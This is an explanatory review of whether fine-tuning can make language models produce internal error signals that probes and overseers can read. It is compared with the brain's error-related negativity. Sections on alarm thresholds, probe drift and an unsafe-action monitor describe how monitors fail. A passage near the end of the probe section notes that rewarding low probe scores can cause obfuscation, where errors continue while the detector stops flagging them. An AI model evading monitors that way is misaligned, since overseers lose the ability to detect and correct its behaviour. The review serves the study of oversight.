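# Can training deliberately create internal error signals that overseers can monitor?

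## What an internal error signal is and how an overseer would read it

An internal error signal is activity inside a language model that differs between outputs that are wrong, or about to be wrong, and outputs that are right. The human brain produces a similar signal, the error-related negativity (ERN), a negative voltage at the scalp that peaks within about 100 milliseconds after a mistaken response. Language models are not ordinarily trained to produce such a signal, but researchers find traces of one in the models' internal activity, and small classifiers can partly read these traces. It is less clear whether fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) can turn them into a dedicated signal that a human or automated overseer could rely on.

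Much of the research concerns hallucinations, a term with no agreed definition. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that counted 31 distinct frameworks for it, and applies the term to any error a model makes, including failures of reasoning. In a narrower sense, a hallucination is fluent but false or unsupported content that the model presents as fact, which some writers prefer to call "confabulation". *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) is narrower still and targets invented details such as names, dates and citations. Detection scores from papers with different definitions are therefore hard to compare.

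### Hidden states and probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The computation runs through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector (a list of numbers) per token and outputs an updated vector of the same length, called the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. Someone reading the model's answer doesn't see the hidden states. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studies a small model with 2.6 billion parameters, 48 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state.

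A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and returns an estimate of some property, here the probability that the output is wrong. The standard linear probe is

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, w picks out one direction in the space of hidden states, and p rises as h lies further along it.

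To find w and b, researchers need outputs already known to be right or wrong. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) studied tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to run outside software. They gave 18 models 750 test cases each, used a program to mark every call as correct or incorrect, and saved the hidden state at the last token of the call. They fitted the probe on 70% of the cases by logistic regression, which adjusts w and b so that p is high for incorrect calls and low for correct ones. They then tested the probe on the other 30%. They did not change the model's own weights.

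Factual prose has no such checking program. Orgad and colleagues mostly used questions with known answers. For long answers, Obeso and colleagues had another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, search the web and label each name, date or citation as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. Such labelling errors affect both how a probe is fitted and how it scores on the test.

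The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random wrong output a higher score than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two right ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The wrong output has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on how common errors are. This makes it convenient for comparing models with different error rates, but a poor guide to what an overseer will experience.

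### From a score to an alarm

An overseer has to choose a threshold and act on the outputs that score above it. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, a detector that catches 80% of the false claims and flags 10% of the true ones will raise 40 correct alarms and 95 mistaken ones, so about 30% of its alarms will be correct. If 200 of the claims are false, about 67% of the same detector's alarms will be correct.

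| Share of claims that are false | Correct alarms | Mistaken alarms | False claims missed | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 4 | 14% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 10 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 40 | 67% |

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a paper on detectors of AI-generated images, gives the general formula for the share of alarms that are correct: π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR). Here π is the share of outputs that are wrong, TPR is the share of wrong outputs that the detector flags, and FPR is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Overlooking π is the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites Bar-Hillel (1980).

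The 5% in the example is realistic for somewhat older systems. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* put the share of incorrect claims at 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 12.9% for GPT-4o. Rates have fallen since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the documentation for an August update, reports that on deliberately hard prompts the model made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than the previous default model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer again on conversations that users had flagged. Neither document gives a rate for ordinary use. As models make fewer errors, a larger share of a fixed-quality detector's alarms are mistaken. Error rates also vary widely by task. The small models in *HalluScan* (2026) hallucinated on 2.5% of commonsense questions and on 93% of a set of questions written to mislead.

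If anything, the assumed detector is slightly more accurate than real ones. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the best probes of Obeso and colleagues caught 68% to 72% of the hallucinated items in long answers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) shows that a hallucination probe scores lower when hallucinations are rarer. The probe's F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are right, was 0.763 on a test set with 34.9% hallucinations and about 0.40 on text from two models that hallucinated nearly 10% of the time. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.879 but 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks.

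A good AUROC can mislead most when the false-alarm rate must be low. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) built a monitor for unsafe actions by an AI agent that reached an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe action. Gao considers 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion, but the example shows that a monitor with a high AUROC can miss every unsafe case at a threshold set for few false alarms. Gao also calculates how false alarms add up when a monitor takes several readings in one task. If each reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the readings are independent, ten readings give a 40% chance of at least one. A long answer can contain hundreds of tokens, so an overseer can infer little about the false-alarm rate per answer from the rate per token.

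### What fine-tuning can change

A plain probe doesn't change the model. To make errors easier to detect, researchers can also train the model itself, often through a LoRA adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), introduced in *LoRA* (2021), keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction, so that the model computes with W + γBA, where γ is a scaling constant and B and A are two thin matrices. Training adjusts only B and A. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and thin matrices of width 16, that means about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA performs as well as training all the weights on the small and medium-sized datasets typical of fine-tuning. An adapter in the layers before a probe changes the hidden states that the probe receives. Joint detection training, in which the detector's loss also updates the model,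 can work this way.

The adapter may also change the model's answers, and a KL penalty limits this. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities are from the original model's, with zero meaning they are identical. Obeso and colleagues minimise (1 − λ) times the probe's loss plus λ times the divergence. On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe alone had an AUROC of 0.8535, and a probe with an adapter and only a light constraint on the model's text reached 0.8938. With a KL penalty at λ = 0.5, the AUROC was 0.8898, the divergence was close to zero, and an automated judge rated the adapted model's answers about level with the original's. The penalty therefore kept nearly all of the gain with little change in behaviour. But it applies only to output probabilities, so hidden states can still change a lot as long as the next-token probabilities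 stay close to the original's.

A detection score may rise after fine-tuning because the model now represents its errors more clearly, because the probe has become better, or because the model makes fewer or different errors. An improvement in one of these is not evidence of an improvement in the others.

A probe can become more accurate without any change to the model. On trivia questions put to Mistral-7b-instruct, Orgad and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.71 from the last token of the response and 0.85 from the token containing the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. A fair test of whether training made the representation clearer therefore requires fitting the same kind of probe to the model before and after training, at the same layer and tokens and with equally many labelled examples. Obeso and colleagues' adapters complicate even this comparison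 because they are as much a part of the detector as of the model. The rise from 0.8535 to 0.8938 could mean that the adapted layers expose information the model already had, or that they do extra detection work.

A model's error rate is also distinct from how detectable its errors are. Among nine models of about 8 billion parameters, Yeats and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately a model called tools and how well a probe detected its mistakes, with accuracy accounting for 0.5% of the variation in AUROC. The sample was small and excluded models with accuracy of 80% or less, which narrows the range, but the result is some evidence against using accuracy as a proxy for detectability. Training for detection can also change the error rate as a side effect. Obeso and colleagues noticed, without measuring it systematically, that some lightly constrained adapters made the model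 more likely to express uncertainty. If a model stops making its most obvious errors, the remaining ones are harder to detect, so the detector's AUROC could fall even though the representation is no worse.

### What an overseer needs from the signal

An overseer can intervene only if the signal comes before or with the error. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes detection before the model writes its answer from detection after the model has processed that answer. *Undercurrent* (2026), a software system for running probes on live services, offers inline probes that can stop a response and asynchronous ones that only observe. Obeso and colleagues tested a system that stopped answering a factual question and replied that it did not know when any token's score passed a threshold. Accuracy rose on the questions it still answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated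 about half of the correct answers.

A simple reader should be able to find the signal. Simple readers take less compute to run, and their results are easier to interpret. A large, flexible classifier might work out for itself whether the answer is right, so an overseer would learn little about the model from its success. The evidence suggests that a simple reader can be enough. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01.

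The signal must also hold on tasks that the probe's training data did not cover, and results on this are mixed. Orgad and colleagues tested probes across ten datasets and found that they transferred between tasks that call for similar skills, such as recalling facts, but otherwise rarely predicted errors better than the model's output probabilities did. Yeats and colleagues had more success with probes trained on some types of tool-call error, which reached an AUROC above 0.75 on other types in many of their models, although every case was still a tool call. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which studies probes that detect cyber misuse, lists unfamiliar kinds of input as a problem that remains difficult.

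The signal must also give an overseer information beyond what the text and output probabilities already show. Gao proves that hidden states cannot add information to the full input. A fixed model computes them from that input, so an ideal reader with all of it could do at least as well without them. A probe's advantage is therefore practical, and only a comparison with real alternatives can establish it. Yeats and colleagues compared probes with perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's own tokens were. Perplexity averaged an AUROC of 0.62 on the smaller models and 0.80 on those with 70 billion parameters, while most probes exceeded 0.80.

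Kirin's experiment shows how a weak baseline can make a probe look more useful than it is. From the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, before the model had stated any answer, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. But a second language model, fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens, did about as well as the probe. On a further set of questions, so did token confidence combined with simple facts about the question. The probe did detect more than question difficulty, since when it compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. Still, an overseer who can already read the reasoning would gain much less from the probe than the comparison with token confidence alone suggests.

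Finally, the signal has to keep working after later training, and the AUROC alone cannot show that it does. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes for harmful prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to probes for errors. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, kept the probe and threshold fixed, and swapped in publicly released updates of the underlying model. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of them. An update that raises every score by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the order of the scores stays the same, but it still pushes many harmless prompts above the threshold. With 950 true claims, the worst case would mean about 144 false alarms instead of 10.

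In all nine comparisons of the study's first phase, running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold brought the false-alarm rate back to its target, with no new labels. Those updates were unrelated to the probe, though. Training that rewards a model for a low probe score is a harder case, because it can lead to obfuscation, where the detector stops flagging the behaviour it should detect even though the behaviour continues.

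## How the brain produces error signals

Researchers discovered the error-related negativity (ERN) in the early 1990s, in people making choices under time pressure. The signal arises without outside feedback, and later work has traced it to individual neurons. The brain is therefore a well-documented example of a system that registers its own mistakes, although researchers still disagree about what the signal measures.

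### What the scalp shows after a mistake

Most ERN studies use the Eriksen flanker task, which Yeung and Summerfield (2012) describe in *Metacognition in human decision-making*. A participant presses one button if the middle letter in a row is H and another if it is S, and tries to ignore the letters on either side, which may match the middle letter (HHH) or not (SHS). With modest time pressure, people can get more than 20% of the mismatched rows wrong. The letters are easy to read, and people usually know at once when they have pressed the wrong button.

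Scalp electrodes record the combined voltage of very many neurons, and the change after any one response is small compared with the background activity. Researchers therefore align the recordings to each button press and average the errors and the correct responses separately. The ERN appears in the average for errors, over the front and centre of the head, and peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds after the response. *Performance monitoring and the medial prefrontal cortex* (van Noordt and Segalowitz, 2012) lists studies that found it after mistakes made with the hand, foot, voice and eyes. The ERN also follows partial errors, in which the muscles for the wrong response twitch but the person does not complete the movement.

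Correct responses often produce a negative voltage with similar timing to the ERN but smaller size, known as the correct-related negativity. Because the two differ in degree, and only as averages, anyone who wanted to use the ERN as an alarm would have to choose a threshold, as with a probe.

The error positivity (Pe) comes later, 200 to 400 milliseconds after the mistake, and is strongest further back on the head, over the parietal cortex. Yeung and Summerfield argue that the ERN is associated with correcting an error and the Pe with detecting it well enough to report it. The ERN begins at about the same time as muscle activity for the corrective movement, and its size varies with how quickly and how often people correct themselves. Such corrections can come within 10 to 20 milliseconds of the error, even when the experimenter has told people not to make them. Reporting an error is slower,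 and distraction interferes with it more.

One experiment they review tested the Pe's role directly. Participants made quick, difficult brightness judgements and said after each one whether they had been right or wrong. The experimenters varied the payments to make people more or less willing to report an error. The size of the Pe varied with these reports, both between payment schemes and from trial to trial, but the size of the ERN did not. Yeung and Summerfield conclude that the Pe reflects a graded level of confidence, and that people report an error when their confidence that they were wrong passes some threshold.

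*Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips* (Pfister, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) also links the ERN to correction. The researchers looked at when people released the button as well as when they pressed it. People held wrong buttons down for less time than right ones, and the size and timing of the ERN varied with how long they held the button. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the ERN reflects the automatic cancelling of an action already under way. That would explain why the ERN can also follow errors that people don't notice.

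### The source of the signal

The ERN is usually attributed to the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. The early evidence came from calculations that work backwards from voltages on the scalp to their source. In 1994, researchers showed that a single source in the cingulate cortex could account for the ERN's pattern. Fu, Sajad and colleagues (2023) explain in *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates* that this evidence is weak because many different arrangements of sources produce the same scalp voltages. The folds of the cortex also differ between people. About 70% of people have an additional groove just above the cingulate groove, which changes the direction of the currents.

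Simultaneous recordings with EEG and functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen, gave better evidence. In one such study, the size of the ERN on individual trials correlated reliably only with activity in a small part of the ACC. *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* (Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2015) adds evidence from seven patients with damage near the front of the ACC.

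Electrodes inside the brain show that the ACC is not the only source of the ERN, and probably not the earliest. Surgeons sometimes implant these electrodes in people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start. In these patients, the ERN peaks in the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), a region above the cingulate cortex that helps to prepare movements, about 100 milliseconds after a button press. It peaks in the cingulate cortex at about 130 milliseconds. When researchers recorded from the cingulate cortex and the neighbouring supplementary motor area at the same time, the cingulate signal appeared only if the supplementary motor area had produced one first. Fu and colleagues infer that the areas above the cingulate cortex detect the error and pass the signal on to it. The voltage on the scalp would then be the sum of at least two signals. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System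 Supervision* lists other possible sources, including the anterior insula and the orbitofrontal cortex.

### Neurons that respond to errors

Recordings from single neurons can show whether a brain region responds to errors as such, but the kind of error signal a researcher finds depends on the design of the task. In *Single Medial Prefrontal Neurons Cope with Error*, Michelet, Bioulac and colleagues (2009) recorded 372 neurons in the cingulate cortex of two macaques. The monkeys saw a fruit shape and had to touch that fruit's usual colour, but the shape sometimes appeared in a misleading colour, such as a red banana. A correct choice earned juice, and an error led to a black screen.

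Seventy-nine of the neurons responded both to the result of a trial and to the circle that announced the next one. They fired more strongly at the black screen than at the juice, and more strongly at the next warning circle after an error (a mean rate of 23.6) than after a success (19.8). The monkeys also made fewer mistakes on trials that followed an error (24.2%) than on trials that followed a correct response (28.7%). These neurons may well help an animal to recover from a mistake. But the black screen appeared at least half a second after the movement had ended, so the experiment shows that the neurons responded to feedback about an error, not that they detected the error themselves.

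Fu (2019) separated the two in *Representations of action monitoring and cognitive control by single neurons*, a doctoral thesis that includes the first report of human neurons that signal self-detected errors. Twenty-nine neurosurgical patients with electrodes in the frontal lobe did the Stroop task, in which a colour word appears in coloured letters, such as "green" in red, and the person has to give the colour of the letters. They made errors on 7.2% of trials. Fu analysed the neurons' activity in the one second between each button press and the feedback.

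Of 1,171 neurons, 830 came from sessions with enough errors to analyse. Of these, 134 of 399 neurons in the cingulate cortex (34%) and 198 of 431 in the pre-SMA (46%) fired at different rates after errors than after correct responses. About a third of these error neurons fired less after an error, and the rest fired more. The signal was strongest before the feedback arrived, and the feedback did not trigger it again. It appeared about 50 milliseconds earlier in the pre-SMA than in the cingulate cortex. The neurons' responses correlated with the size of the ERN recorded by the same electrodes on the same trial.

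A single error neuron detects errors poorly. Fu measured how well each one distinguished errors from correct responses on individual trials. The average AUROC, the same measure used for probes, was 0.61 in the cingulate cortex and 0.60 in the pre-SMA. Those averages include only neurons that had already passed a statistical test for signalling errors, so a neuron picked at random would do worse. Any reliable error signal in the brain must therefore come from many neurons together.

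The signal is also related to how people behave after an error. Patients responded an average of 64 milliseconds more slowly on correct trials that followed an error than on those that followed another correct trial. The amount of slowing was related to how closely error neurons tracked the local ERN in the cingulate cortex, but not in the pre-SMA. This suggests that the cingulate cortex is more involved in using the error signal than in producing it. In the two areas, 12% to 14% of neurons carried information about an error into the next trial, and most of these were not error neurons.

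According to Fu and colleagues, most error neurons in the human medial frontal cortex respond to errors across tasks, while the responses of the rest depend on the task. This is more encouraging than the mixed results for probes on language models. However, the tasks were similar, and mostly required people to suppress a habitual response and press a button. Signals of conflict between responses seem to generalise less well. The review *Cognitive Control* describes a study that used electrodes in the human brain. Researchers could decode conflict within each of three tasks, but the signals did not carry over from one task to another.

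### Three accounts of what the ERN measures

**Conflict between responses.** Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen proposed in 2004 that the brain has no need of a dedicated error detector. Their account relies on the fact that people go on processing a stimulus after they have responded to it. A common model of quick choices, the drift-diffusion model, describes the decision as a running total x of the evidence for one response over the other:

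x(t) = x(t − 1) + δ + cW

Here δ is the average evidence gained per time step, W is random noise, and c sets the size of the noise. The person responds when x reaches an upper limit θ or a lower limit −θ. Suppose the upper limit stands for the correct button, so δ is positive. Noise can still carry x to the lower limit first, especially when time pressure leads the person to accept a small θ. Evidence continues to arrive after the wrong press, and x tends to drift back towards the correct side. The psychologist Patrick Rabbitt compared this to a committee that decides too early and sees its mistake as the remaining votes come in. In his experiments from the 1960s onwards, people were worse at detecting their errors when the stimulus was shown only briefly, which supports the idea.

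While the total is on its way back, both responses are partly active. In the conflict account, conflict is the product of their activations. The product is 0.09 when the activations are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 when both are 0.5. On an error, the product peaks just after the button press, as the correct response catches up, and this peak is the ERN. When someone responds correctly to a mismatched row, the peak comes before the button press because the outer letters activate the wrong response early.

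The account predicts that the signal should be graded and depend on the strength of both responses. The ERN after partial errors fits this, as does the ERN's link with correction. Single-neuron recordings are harder to reconcile with the account. If errors are just a case of high conflict, the neurons that respond to errors should also respond when a mismatched stimulus creates conflict before the response. Fu found that 81% of error neurons in the cingulate cortex and 87% of those in the pre-SMA did not, and the overlap was no larger than expected by chance. Fu and colleagues later reported that conflict before a response and conflict after it involve different neurons. A version of the account with separate detectors for the two would still be consistent with these results, but it would lose much of the original's simplicity.

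**A learned prediction of reward.** Holroyd and Coles argued in 2002 that the ERN shows the moment when events turn out worse than expected. They relied on a standard idea from reinforcement learning, the reward prediction error:

prediction error = reward received + new expected reward − old expected reward

On their account, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, make this comparison all the time. When the result is negative, dopamine neurons briefly fire less. This drop reaches the ACC, which then produces the ERN.

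As someone learns a task, the prediction error after a mistake shifts from the feedback to the button press. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. A beginner who is guessing expects 0.5 points whichever button they press. Pressing the wrong one doesn't change that expectation, so the prediction error of −0.5 comes only with the feedback. Someone who knows the task may expect 0.9 points on seeing the stimulus. As soon as they press the wrong button, their expectation falls to 0, so the prediction error of −0.9 comes with the button press. The feedback then produces no further prediction error, because they already expected it.

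The theory therefore predicts that one mechanism produces both the ERN and the feedback-related negativity, a similar voltage that appears about 250 milliseconds after negative external feedback. The two have overlapping patterns on the scalp. But *Predictive error detection in pianists*, by Maidhof, Pitkäniemi and Tervaniemi (2013), cites studies in which unexpectedly good feedback also produced the feedback-related negativity, which a signal for "worse than expected" should not do. Recordings from monkeys raise another problem. In the supplementary eye field, a frontal area that helps control eye movements, the neurons that responded to errors were distinct from those that responded to winning or losing a reward, and only the error neurons' activity predicted the size of the ERN. In the monkeys' cingulate cortex, however, many error neurons also responded when an expected reward did not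 arrive. Fu and colleagues propose testing whether dopamine neurons respond to an error before or after the frontal error neurons do. An earlier response would support the theory of Holroyd and Coles, while a later one would mean that the dopamine signal is probably a consequence of the frontal one.

In Alexander and Brown's 2011 model, the medial frontal cortex learns to predict how likely each outcome is, given the situation and the planned action. It compares these predictions with what happens and is most active when a likely outcome fails to occur, whether that outcome is good or bad. If someone presses the correct button 95% of the time, an error produces a strong signal because the outcome that failed to occur had a predicted probability of 0.95. The same error produces a weaker signal in someone who succeeds only 60% of the time, since the predicted probability was 0.6. In this model,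 apparent conflict effects are a by-product of prediction, because a mismatched stimulus triggers predictions for more than one response.

This account predicts that signals are larger when errors are rarer and that unexpectedly good outcomes also produce signals, so the results with unexpectedly good feedback support it. It fits the monkeys' cingulate neurons better than their pre-SMA neurons, most of which respond to errors but not to unexpected rewards.

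A division of labour between brain regions could explain why each account fits some of the data. Fu and colleagues suggest that the pre-SMA and its neighbours receive a copy of the command for the chosen action and compare it with a prediction of the action that the goal requires. Neurons that fire more after errors would respond to a mismatch between the two, and those that fire less would respond to a match. The cingulate cortex would learn to predict how often errors occur, and would adjust how cautiously the person responds when errors are more frequent than predicted. The comparison does not seem to need sensation from the moving limb, because a patient who had lost that sensation still had a largely normal ERN. Much of the proposal is untested, but it fits the order in which the signals appear. Some findings don't distinguish between the accounts. *Rapid adaptive adjustments of selective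 attention following errors* reports that the size of the ERN on a single trial predicts how attention shifts afterwards, and notes that this supports both the conflict theory and the reward theory.

Most of this research concerns slips, in which a person has all the information needed for the correct response but acts too soon. Yeung and Summerfield contrast slips with errors in tasks that stay difficult however long the person takes. In those tasks, people are often unsure whether they were right but rarely certain they were wrong. The brain can only compare the action taken with the correct one if it has worked out the correct one. The ERN is therefore a better analogy for a language model that has the right answer in its hidden states but writes a different one than for a model that invents a citation because it has no information about the real one.

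### Signals that come before the error

An ERN comes after an action, too late to prevent it. Pianists provide some evidence of an earlier signal. In *Nobody Is Perfect*, Maidhof, Rieger and colleagues (2009) recorded ten highly trained pianists playing patterns from memory with both hands while blindfolded. They analysed cases where one hand hit a wrong key and the other hit the right one, on average 62 per pianist, and compared them with 682 correct keystrokes. The voltage over the middle of the scalp was more negative before wrong notes, and the difference was largest about 100 milliseconds before the note sounded. The pianists also played wrong notes more softly, at 59 on a scale from 0 to 127 compared with 64 for correct notes, and after a longer gap, 407 milliseconds instead of 367.

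In *Detecting Wrong Notes in Advance*, Herrojo Ruiz, Jabusch and Altenmuller (2009) found a similar negative voltage about 70 milliseconds before wrong notes in faster playing, and traced it to the ACC. It appeared whether or not the pianists could hear themselves, so the sound of the wrong note cannot have caused it. Maidhof (2013), in *Error monitoring in musicians*, explains the signal with a forward model, a mechanism that uses a copy of the movement command to predict the movement's result. If the predicted note differs from the intended one, the brain can begin correcting the movement before the key is fully down, which would also account for the softer touch.

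A follow-up experiment made this interpretation less certain. Pianists slow down before wrong notes, so the earlier studies had compared slow keystrokes with faster ones, and some of the difference in voltage could have been left over from the previous note. In 2013, Maidhof and colleagues recorded 19 pianists, tracking their fingers with cameras, and could analyse the data from ten. A negative voltage again appeared about 50 milliseconds before wrong notes. When the researchers compared wrong notes only with correct notes played at the same tempo, the pattern looked much the same but fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058).

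The cameras also showed when each finger touched its key. For wrong notes, this was about 60 milliseconds before the sound. The researchers found no difference between wrong and correct notes before that contact. The pianists may therefore have felt that they were on the wrong key, in which case the signal comes before the sound but depends on touch. But the correct note just before a wrong one had a similar negative voltage, which began before the finger touched the key. Given the tempo, that is roughly 200 milliseconds before the wrong note. With ten pianists and several borderline results, the experiment does not establish how early the brain detects a wrong note.

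Much slower changes also precede errors. Tom Eichele, Stefan Debener and colleagues (2008) scanned 13 people with fMRI during a flanker task. *Prediction of human errors by maladaptive changes in brain networks*, a conference abstract on this study, describes two trends that started up to 30 seconds before an error. The precuneus, part of a network that is usually less active when people concentrate on a task, gradually became less suppressed. At the same time, activity declined in frontal regions that help maintain effort. Live Science's *How Wandering Minds Lead to Mistakes* presented the result as a sign of a wandering mind.

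These changes appear long before an error, but they only raise its probability and don't show that one is about to happen. *Neural markers of errors as endophenotypes in neuropsychiatric disorders* points out that they are not specific to errors. An overseer could use such a pattern to identify periods that need closer checking, but not to reject a particular response.

Early warnings may also depend on the task. Several EEG studies of tasks where the stimulus suggests competing responses had found a more positive voltage on the trial before an error. *Foreshadowing of Performance Accuracy by Event-Related Potentials* (Masaki, Murphy and colleagues, 2012) tested a task without that competition. Participants responded to an arrow that switched between up and down on 95% of trials, and they tended to make errors when it repeated. When the researchers compared trials with similar reaction times,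 they found no evidence of the positive voltage before errors.

### What learning contributes

The clearest evidence that learning shapes the brain's error signal comes from experiments by Holroyd and Coles, in which participants had to discover which button went with which stimulus. As Yeung and Summerfield describe the result, the negative voltage at first followed the feedback, then moved to the response as people learned the correct buttons. The reward theory predicts this shift, which resembles the way dopamine signals move from a reward to the cue that predicts it. However, comparing the response with the correct action would also produce the shift, because a person can't make that comparison before learning the correct action.

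People in these experiments learned the task, and an error signal at the moment of response came with that knowledge, without being trained directly. Activity in the ACC may also support learning, because fMRI studies found that activity there at the time of a wrong response predicted whether people would get the same item right later. Researchers don't know how error neurons change as someone learns several tasks. Fu and colleagues predict that general error signals will be present from the start of a new task and that task-specific ones will develop with practice, but they leave this for future experiments to test.

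There is only weak evidence that direct training can improve people's judgement of their own errors. Carpenter and colleagues (2019) had participants make visual judgements over many sessions and rate their confidence in each judgement. One group earned money according to how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and a control group earned money for accuracy alone. Only the first group's confidence ratings became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

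Rouy and colleagues (2022) identified two problems with the design. The first session offered no reward, so people may simply have tried harder in later sessions, when their ratings affected their pay. The instructions for the confidence scale also did not match how the experimenters rewarded the ratings, so some of the apparent improvement could have come from people working out how to use the scale. When Rouy and colleagues ran a preregistered version that rewarded every session and gave consistent instructions, they found moderate evidence that the training had no effect.

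## When the brain's error signal and behaviour disagree

People sometimes make a mistake that produces a clear ERN and then say they made no mistake. They can also report a mistake that produced almost no ERN. These cases show which parts of the brain's response to an error depend on each other, and how reliably one part can substitute for the rest.

### Errors that people do not report

People make few unnoticed errors in button-press tasks but many in eye-movement tasks. *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors* (Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues, 2001) used the antisaccade task, in which a person has to look away from a spot that suddenly appears. The spot attracts the eyes automatically, so people often glance at it, look quickly to the other side, and believe they looked the right way from the start.

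Fifteen students did 800 trials each. One second after the spot appeared, a cross marked the place where their eyes should have been, and they pressed the space bar if they thought they had looked towards the spot. They looked the wrong way on 18.6% of the analysed trials and did not report 60% of these errors. They reported an error they had not made on only 1.5% of trials.

The ERN followed reported and unreported errors alike, with no reliable difference in size (p = 0.28), but the Pe was much larger after reported errors. The students also took longer to begin their next correct eye movement after a reported error (349 milliseconds) than after an unreported one (321) or on average (323). They corrected about 97% of all their errors, and they corrected unreported errors sooner than reported ones, after 200 milliseconds instead of 314. They therefore corrected their eye movements whether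 or not they knew about the error, which fits the link Yeung and Summerfield draw between the ERN and correction.

A p-value of 0.28 from 15 people doesn't show that the two ERNs were equal. The students also gave their answers at least a second after the spot appeared, so they may have noticed some errors briefly and then forgotten them. The unreported eye movements were also smaller than the reported ones (7.8 degrees compared with 8.7), so the two kinds of error differed in more than awareness.

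### The dispute over unnoticed errors

Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, count eleven studies that found an ERN of similar size for noticed and unnoticed errors, six that found a larger ERN for noticed errors, and three more whose results point the same way as those six. In five of the studies that found no significant difference, the ERN was still somewhat larger for noticed errors.

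Small samples could explain part of this disagreement. Orr and Hester pooled fMRI data from 56 people across three studies and found more activity in the ACC after noticed errors than after unnoticed ones. One of those studies had found no such difference on its own. However, small samples can't explain why unnoticed errors produced a larger negative voltage than correct responses in most of the eleven studies, because a lack of data doesn't usually create a difference.

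Shalgi and Deouell suspect that people half noticed many of the errors classed as "unnoticed". Someone who is fairly sure of having made a mistake, but not sure enough to say so, leaves it unreported. Suppose a suspected error produces an ERN of 8 microvolts and an unsuspected one produces none. In a cautious group that reports few of its suspicions, suspected errors might make up three quarters of the unreported ones, and the average ERN for "unnoticed" errors would be 6 microvolts. In a group that reports most of its suspicions, the share might be one quarter and the average 2 microvolts. The two groups' results would seem to conflict even though the participants' brains responded in the same way.

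Shalgi and Deouell tested this idea by asking people to judge after each response whether it had been right, and then to bet money on that judgement. When people made an error but bet a lot that they had been right, the ERN was no larger than the small negative voltage that follows a correct response. When they reported an error and bet a lot on that report, it was significantly larger. When they bet little, the voltage was in between, whether the response had been right or wrong. Shalgi and Deouell conclude that no clear electrical evidence remains for error detection without awareness.

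Shalgi and Deouell's account predicts that the ERN for reported errors should be larger when people report only the errors they are sure of. But in the experiment with brightness judgements and varying payments, that ERN was the same size under both payment schemes, which they acknowledge they find hard to reconcile with their own result. Yeung and Summerfield describe the ERN in that experiment as unrelated to people's reports. According to Shalgi and Deouell, however, it was larger for reported errors than for unreported ones when the payments favoured caution.

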